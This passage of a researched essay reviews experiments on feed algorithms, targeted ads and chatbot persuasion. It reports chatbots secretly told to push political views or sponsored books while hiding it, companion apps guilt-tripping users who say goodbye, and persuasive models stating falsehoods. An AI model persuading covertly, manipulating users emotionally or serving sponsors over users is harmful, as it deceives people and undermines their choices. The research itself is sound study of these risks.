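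The distinction is right, and click data alone often can't tell the two apart. Noise is less of an obstacle for a large platform. In the ten-round example, B brings 1.5 more clicks than A on average. If the app shows A to one user and B to another, chance typically shifts the difference between them by about 1.9 clicks, which hides the effect. With 1,000 users in each group, chance shifts the average difference by only about 0.06 clicks, so even an effect a tenth as large would probably be detectable.

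Finding a sequence that works is much harder. With 1,000 items, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten, and most of them probably don't change anyone's tastes much. The simulations avoid this problem by offering the system only a few choices and guaranteeing that some of them change people. Field experiments are needed to find out how easily real people's tastes change.

### Drift without planning

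A system can also change people's preferences without planning ahead. Suppose a man clicks on 52% of football videos and 50% of music videos. A system that picks the video he is most likely to click on next shows him football. If each football video makes him one percentage point more likely to click on the next, then after 20 of them he clicks on 72% of football videos and still on 50% of music videos. The system does not calculate its effect on him, but its choices widen the gap that leads it to show him football. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system that did not plan ahead also pushed tastes in one direction, though less strongly than the one that did.

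Retraining the system can make such changes last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a system that rarely shows someone music learns little about whether he would like it. The paper describes a field experiment in which a temporary change to people's feeds had lasting effects because the system had learned from their responses. In such a case, the system's estimate of a user has changed, but his tastes may not have.

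People who write posts adapt too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* mentions that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

The football fan's drift differs from what Russell describes, because it strengthens whatever the fan liked best at the start, even if another taste would be more profitable. A company's own testing can push users towards the more profitable taste. Suppose it compares two versions of the app from the ten-round example, both of which look only one round ahead. The second version has a fault that makes it overestimate B, so it shows B to everyone. For three rounds it gets fewer clicks than the first version. But if the company counts clicks over all ten rounds, the faulty version gets 7.5 and the first version gets 6, so the company adopts the faulty one.

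The same kind of selection led short-sighted programs to cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' test. The engineers may never find out why the second version won. Companies have good reason to run long tests, since short ones favour clickbait. But in a long test, a version that changes its users also has more time to win.

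## What experiments on feeds and targeted advertising have found

Testing Harari's third premise, that whoever can predict people can change them, requires evidence from real users as well as simulations. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the feeds or adverts of randomly chosen people and measure the uplift.

Researchers often report the uplift in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A 0.1 SD increase in happiness would move a person from being happier than 50% of the population to being happier than 54%.

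### Facebook's experiment on its users' moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which involved 689,003 people. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and another saw fewer that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

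Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of roughly the same size. None of these differences exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that they still mattered because even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

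Counting words is a crude way to measure feelings. Someone whose feed contains fewer weddings and new babies has less reason to write "congratulations", whatever her mood. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying can't explain why people who saw fewer positive posts also used more negative words, but this increase was the smallest of the four effects, at 0.001 standard deviations.

The paper caused an outcry, mostly because nobody had asked the users for permission. Kramer and colleagues argued that people had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, though *Forbes* reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock taught, had decided that its rules on human research didn't apply, because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. The journal let the paper stand, but its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, added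 an expression of concern. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the US rules for research on people, but that it may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

Anyone who thinks hidden influence wrongs people can object to the experiment, even though it changed only about one word in a thousand. The same objection would apply to the tests that platforms routinely run to increase engagement, which they rarely publish.

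### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran an experiment with about 1,700 Facebook users. They paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, part of which people spent watching television and being with family and friends. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised by about 0.16 standard deviations.

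Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, describe a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week, so that everyone experienced deactivation. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD in the Facebook group and 0.041 SD in the Instagram group, though the Instagram result wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

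Reason (2025) reports the objections that fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and that its questions aren't clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. The volunteers also knew that they were in an experiment, which may have affected their answers. But the study could equally have missed an effect. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had spent that time off their phones.

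### Switching the ranking off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested the effects of algorithmic ranking by giving randomly chosen users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms, which is good evidence that ranking keeps users there longer, as the companies want. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer uncivil ones. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

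Leaving the platforms that year also made little or no difference to people's political views, their opinion of the other parties or their beliefs about election fraud, according to *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024).

Critics later pointed out that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during the same election. The experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

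### Switching the ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a political effect by testing the switch from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one as well as the reverse. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed.

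Among these people, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching did not measurably change party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

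Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off did not change political opinions. The algorithm had promoted conservative activists, and some users had begun to follow them. Gauthier and colleagues think opinions did not change because these users still saw the activists' posts in the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. The 2020 experiments on Meta's platforms only switched ranking off, so they could have missed an effect that had already happened.

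This is plausible but not certain, because users who had chosen a chronological feed may be easier to influence, or harder to shift back. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, on one platform in one summer. An audit, *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), found a political slant on another platform, but audits don't measure how recommendations affect viewers.

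### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025) tested a single change to the feed, whereas the X experiment changed thousands of things at once. The researchers built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Over the last seven days of a ten-day study, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others.

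People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be as low as 0.15 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the usual trend in American polarisation, which sounds dramatic mainly because that trend is well under a point a year. About three-quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

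*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity and demoted insults, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Users had slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

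In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's lead researcher admits that the effect is small but expects a larger one if a platform adopted such a ranking. The project's browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if hostility no longer got them readers. These guesses are reasonable, but nobody has tested them on a whole platform.

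Both experiments suggest that a company could make its users a little less hostile without losing much engagement. They also support the third premise, because Piccardi and colleagues could make people more or less hostile with the same software.

### Whether the changes last

The effects on mood seem short-lived. People in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment felt about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, while scrolling through a feed with less hostility, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in their emotions.

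The 2018 study comes closer to showing a changed preference. Several weeks after the payments ended, people who had left Facebook were still using it about a fifth less than the control group. They may have come to like Facebook less, or they may just have lost the habit of opening the app.

People may have followed new accounts on X because their interests had changed, or only because they had found people they already agreed with. The researchers didn't go back months later to ask them which it was. No experiment described here followed people for years, so nobody knows whether a feed can change real people's tastes as much as it does in simulations.

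### Adverts matched to personality

In 2013 Kosinski and colleagues suggested that advertisers could adapt their messages to a customer's personality. Sandra Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave and David Stillwell tested this in 2017 with three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't offer targeting by personality, so the researchers selected people whose likes tend to go with a trait. Liking the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for instance, suggested introversion.

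The largest campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women. The advert for extraverts had the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the one for introverts had "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women whose advert matched their presumed personality were about 50% more likely to buy something.

But the campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to only 390 purchases. If half the women saw a matching advert, about 236 of the purchases came from that half and 154 from the other. Matching would then explain 82 extra purchases among the nearly 1.6 million women who saw a matching advert, or one for every 19,000. That might still be worthwhile for a retailer, since a second advert costs little to write.

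Personality matching may not have caused even those 82 purchases. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook doesn't deliver adverts at random. Its software tries to show each advert to the people in the advertiser's chosen audience who are most likely to respond. The women who saw the extravert advert may therefore have differed in age or shopping habits from those who saw the other one, and this could have produced the extra sales. Matz and colleagues replied that the delivery software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but without random assignment we can't tell how much of the 50% came from matching personalities.

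Ben Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by assigning political messages themselves in survey experiments. They tested the messages in advance and used machine learning to choose the best one for each person. In one of two studies, this targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternative strategies, mainly because of its effect on one of the two policies tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain. An advertiser may therefore need to know only someone's party or age, not their psychological profile or brain data.

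Real political campaigns have small effects too. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020, in an experiment with two million voters in battleground states. Eight months of adverts had no detectable effect on average turnout. The adverts seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. Stray and colleagues cite another experiment from that election, which removed political adverts from people's feeds and found no effect on their political attitudes.

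### What Cambridge Analytica achieved

Harari gives Cambridge Analytica as his example of a company that "hacked humans". In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it could predict "the personality of every single adult in the United States of America".

Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data improperly, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that it had deceived users to collect it. Facebook estimated that the company may have received information about as many as 87 million users, nearly all of them friends of the few hundred thousand people who had installed a personality quiz.

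There is no good evidence that the company's personality profiles changed an election. It worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, but *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that the company's executives had conceded they didn't use the profiles there. Ted Cruz's campaign, an earlier client, had used the profiles and lost confidence in them. In one test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters the company had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate.

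Britain's data protection regulator, which had seized Cambridge Analytica's servers, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard. It also found that staff had worried about the gap between what the company told outsiders and what it could do. Nobody has published an experiment comparing voters who saw the company's adverts with similar voters who didn't. Its profiles may have had some effect, but the main evidence for a large one is the company's own sales pitch. The company wronged people by taking their data, whether or not it influenced any of them.

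### Doctorow's objection

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, thinks critics of the technology industry often make this mistake. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a reply to Zuboff, he argues that they repeat the industry's boasts. He says a company that sells advertising has an incentive to claim that it can control minds, and critics who believe the claim help to promote the company.

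Doctorow thinks most of what looks like mind control comes from more ordinary practices. Companies find people who already want a product or hold an opinion, and show them something that fits. They also lie, and they dominate their markets, so that whatever Google puts at the top of its results becomes the answer for anyone who doesn't look elsewhere. He accepts that some tricks bypass people's judgement, but thinks they wear off as people get used to them. He thinks monopoly explains the industry's power much better than persuasion does.

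Experiments at eBay by the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis supported his doubts about advertising. When the company stopped buying adverts that appeared in searches for its own name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked on them came through the ordinary search results instead. In the economists' wider tests, most of the advertising money went on frequent customers who would have bought just as much without the adverts.

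There is also evidence that people stay on platforms for reasons other than persuasion. Sunstein (2026) concludes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that many people use social media because other people do, and that they know they would be better off if everyone used it less. In a study of American students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave the app for a month while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together.

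Doctorow's explanation doesn't rule out persuasion. X's feed changed people's opinions in seven weeks, even though X has no monopoly on political news. Monopoly and persuasion can also reinforce each other. Rival candidates' adverts partly cancel each other out, but nobody outside X can run a competing algorithm in its feed.

### Small averages and large populations

People who worry about these effects reply that they can matter a great deal across a population even when they are small on average. The table shows what the main results would mean for a person who started exactly in the middle.

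| Change | Outcome | Effect | The person now exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | Better well-being | 0.09 SD | 53.6% of people |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | Better mood | 0.060 SD | 52.4% |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | Better mood | 0.041 SD | 51.6% |
| Switching on X's algorithm, 2023 | More conservative opinions | 0.12 SD | 54.8% |
| Five alternative rankings, 2024 | Less polarisation | 0.027 SD | 51.1% |

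A friend probably wouldn't notice any of these changes. But suppose Facebook lowers the mood of 100 million people by 0.06 SD each, and that moods follow a bell curve. If 5 million of them would otherwise have been miserable, about 5.65 million now will be. Even smaller effects can decide an election. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes, so about 6,000 of his voters switching to Trump would have reversed the result.

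A small average effect can also come from large effects on a few people. If 6% of users feel worse by one standard deviation and nobody else is affected, the average is again 0.06 SD. In the 2020 study, the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, and the Facebook effect from people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the patterns could be due to chance. The study excluded anyone under 18.

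An essay in the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media harms adolescents on a scale visible in whole populations. It reports that the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media. Experiments on individuals are poorly suited to testing for population-wide harm, because a girl who deletes Instagram still goes to school with people who use it. She may miss out on their parties and still face the same gossip. Removing social media from everyone could have a much larger effect than these experiments suggest, or an effect in the opposite direction.

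### Habit and addictive design

A platform can also keep people scrolling without predicting anything about them individually, because infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications can work the same way on everyone. This kind of influence doesn't depend on the second premise.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, note that social media and smartphone use are among the activities over which people most often feel they lack self-control. In the experiment that let people limit their own phone use, they also paid some participants to use social media less for three weeks. Use fell by nearly an hour a day, and was still about 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

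Asking people to cut down doesn't work nearly as well. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes studies that asked young adults to limit their use. Of 346 participants asked to stay under 30 minutes a day, only 10% managed it for even one week. Another group had a limit of an hour and daily reminders, and more than half of them exceeded it on all 21 days. Participants' well-being didn't improve, but they had hardly changed their behaviour. Failing to keep to the limit doesn't prove addiction, since the researchers chose it and some participants may have seen no reason to obey it.

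In 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for damage to a young woman's mental health. She says she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July 2026, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported a few days later that YouTube, which Google owns, had also appealed. A higher court could still reverse the verdict.

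The verdict is consistent with the small average effects found in experiments, because a product can seriously harm one child while hardly affecting most adults. It is weaker evidence about cause and effect than an experiment, since nobody can observe how the same woman would have grown up without Instagram or YouTube. But a trial can produce evidence of what a company knew and intended, which an experiment on users can't. The $6 million is trivial for Meta and Google, and the larger risk to them is that other juries will reach the same conclusion in the many similar lawsuits that young people, parents and school districts have brought.

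## Persuasion and selling by chatbots

The platforms that the Los Angeles jury judged choose which of other people's videos to show. A chatbot writes its own messages, so it can respond to what someone says. If a feed shows a woman an advert for a pension and she thinks she is too young to need one, she scrolls past. A chatbot can answer her objection. It can also ask why she feels that way, and she may mention that her father lost his savings, which a record of her clicks would not show.

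A chatbot also has more to choose from than a feed, which can only pick from existing posts. A language model can write a dozen possible replies to one person and send the one that another model predicts will work best.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, a model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

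Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word argument it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Some of this difference may come from the amount of text, since a nine-minute conversation usually contains more than 200 words. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Personal information added very little to persuasion. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on this information together with nine facts such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The result is evidence against the idea that a persuader needs to know people intimately, but the experiment tested only part of that idea, because a few facts reveal much less about someone than a year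 of confidences would. The 0.43 points also exclude any benefit from responding to what participants say during the conversation, since a model without personal information can do that too.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned language models one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that focus more on the listener did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out people's experiences through sympathetic questions.

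The models often got facts wrong. Checks found 81% of their claims accurate overall, but when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up persuaded people no better. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce a lot of claims runs out of true ones.

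Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a far larger commercial model. A political group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, whatever restrictions the large companies put on theirs.

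### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), 19 professional canvassers and the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters could choose the issues and prepare for three weeks. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text with a human or an AI and weren't told which.

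| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

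The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

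Harari fears a hacker who wins by finding a person's weak points, whereas these chatbots won by supplying more arguments than anyone could check. They may also have picked up on weak points, but a large advantage in reading people should have remained when their speed was limited.

The AI also affected donations in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence. Canvassers usually speak to people face to face, so the text format probably put them at a disadvantage.

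A single conversation can clearly change a choice, but most of the effects faded over the following months, leaving only a slight change in opinion. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When participants from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

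### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss an issue with a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them. Someone who wants to use a chatbot to manipulate the public in secret is limited to the topics that users happen to raise.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid participants to use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups for another eight weeks.

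- One group used the ordinary chatbot.
- For a second group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally.
- A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

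Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated support for it as a hypothetical vote. The open conversation shifted this vote by 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7).

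One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did hear the argument with a simple relationship:

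average effect = extra share of people who heard the argument × effect on those people

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

Even people who heard the hidden argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The overall effect was smaller by a factor of two because the argument came up rarely, and by a further factor of about five because it was weak when it did. It typically took up 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one. Users whose conversations gave more openings for the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

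Users in the hidden group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more customers.

### Whether persuasion has to be open to work

Persuasion was strong when people could see it but weak when they couldn't, which counts against the claim that chatbots can secretly make large changes to people's political opinions. If manipulation means hidden influence, the strongest effects weren't manipulation, at least as far as the persuader's aim was concerned. They could be on Klenk's definition, because a system that sends whichever reply changes the most minds does so whether or not that reply gives people a good reason.

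Still, the experiment tested only one fairly cautious method. The researchers changed the chatbot's instructions but didn't train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company could tilt its chatbot's answers on hundreds of subjects at once. Outsiders could detect this, but someone would have to ask the same questions regularly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, started to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, which was obvious without an audit.

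Feeds may be better suited to hidden political influence than chatbots. X's algorithm moved the opinions of people who switched to it by 0.12 standard deviations in about seven weeks. The two studies measured different opinions in different people, so the comparison is rough. But people see political posts in a feed whether or not they ask for them, while only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

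### A shopping assistant that promotes certain books

People do raise the subject themselves when they want to buy something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers picked a random fifth of the books shown to each person, marked these as sponsored, and promoted them in one of five ways.

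| Method | People who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

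The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting the sponsored books first had little effect on how often people chose them, even in a chatbot, but telling the chatbot to sell them had a very large effect. Labels didn't significantly reduce this effect. Hiding the persuasion weakened the effect, as in the political experiment, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with ordinary search.

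Hidden persuasion probably worked better here because the readers had asked for advice and had no settled opinion to defend. The chatbot also described all the options. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding doubts about the other books and describing them dully, and readers can't easily notice when a description lacks enthusiasm. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which real shoppers can do.

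The chatbot didn't make people want a book more, so the sponsors gained at the expense of other publishers. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and only 30 to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five methods. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it changed their minds.

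The other readers' loyalty to the sponsored book may only show that one well-reviewed novel is about as good as another, though Salvi and colleagues take it as a sign of conviction. The books in the catalogue came from lists of the decade's best, so a reader lost little by taking a sponsored one, but someone who chose a mortgage this way could lose a lot more.

Other experiments have had broadly similar results. ProMarket describes one in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. In Tang and Shin's experiment (*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, 2026), 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. One version hid adverts in its answers, for instance by recommending a particular calorie-counting app to someone who wanted a diet plan. Another version labelled its adverts, but half of its users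 said they hadn't noticed any. The adverts made the chatbot 3 to 4% worse at many tasks, but many people preferred the answers with adverts and found them friendlier.

### Advertising in real chatbots in 2026

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that the adverts were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. That is about a dollar a year for each weekly user, which gives the company a strong incentive to earn more per person. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

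According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see a labelled advert below an answer. OpenAI states that adverts do not influence the answers and that advertisers can't see anybody's chats. It doesn't place adverts near conversations about health or politics, and it doesn't accept political advertising.

These adverts are more like the search results in the book experiment than its persuasive chatbots. If OpenAI keeps to its rules, it is therefore not using the chatbot persuasion that worked so well there. Outsiders would find it much harder to check that money never affects an answer than to check whether a label appears.

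OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to choose which adverts to show. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. If users leave personalisation and memory on, the system can also draw on past chats. Someone who complains about her job on Monday could see an advert for a training course on Tuesday. OpenAI promises not to share her chats with the training company, but it can still use them to sell the company advertising aimed at her. She can turn personalisation off, or accept fewer free messages to avoid adverts altogether.

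Advertisers know little about how ChatGPT matches adverts to conversations. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) explains that OpenAI's system writes its own search queries to do this, and that advertisers can't see them. This is good for privacy, but it makes it harder for anyone outside the company to find out what the system infers about people.

OpenAI is also moving towards conversational adverts. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. A user who clicks on an advert can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. She knows who she is talking to, as she would in a shop. But labels barely helped the readers in the book experiment, so this knowledge may protect her less than one would hope.

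Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see on its platforms. More than a billion people used Meta AI every month at the time. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can adjust their advert settings but can't opt out, though Meta excludes some conversations. According to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the company also collects what other people tell its AI about a user. It may therefore hold information about someone who has never talked to Meta AI, for example because a relative asked for advice about dealing with them.

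These policies are solid evidence for the fourth premise, that companies have the motive and the reach. They don't show how much the chat data improves the adverts. Neither company has published an experiment that compares sales with and without that data.

### Companions and attachment

"AI could be a great manipulative psychopath," Harari told Jiménez Barca in July 2026. A month later he predicted that AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, would learn what triggers their users' emotions. If he is right, the experiments with strangers underestimate the danger, because people trust friends more than strangers and tell them more.

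The best evidence that companion chatbots use emotional tactics on their users concerns goodbyes. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 1,200 responses that six popular companion apps gave to users who said they were leaving. Roughly 40% of the responses used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some companions made the user feel guilty, for instance by saying that they existed only for him. Others hinted at something he would miss, or carried on as if he hadn't said goodbye. One of the six apps, which was designed to support mental health, never used these tactics, so a friendly chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

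De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on American adults in controlled chats. The most effective made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. The multiple is so large partly because people normally write almost nothing at that point. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Many of the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that measures only the length of each chat could harm its business without realising it.

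These buttons are crude. A companion chatbot needs no information about someone's deepest fears to make him feel rude for leaving, and the same guilt trip works on many people. The experiment therefore supports the third premise, that software can change what people do, but provides little evidence for the second.

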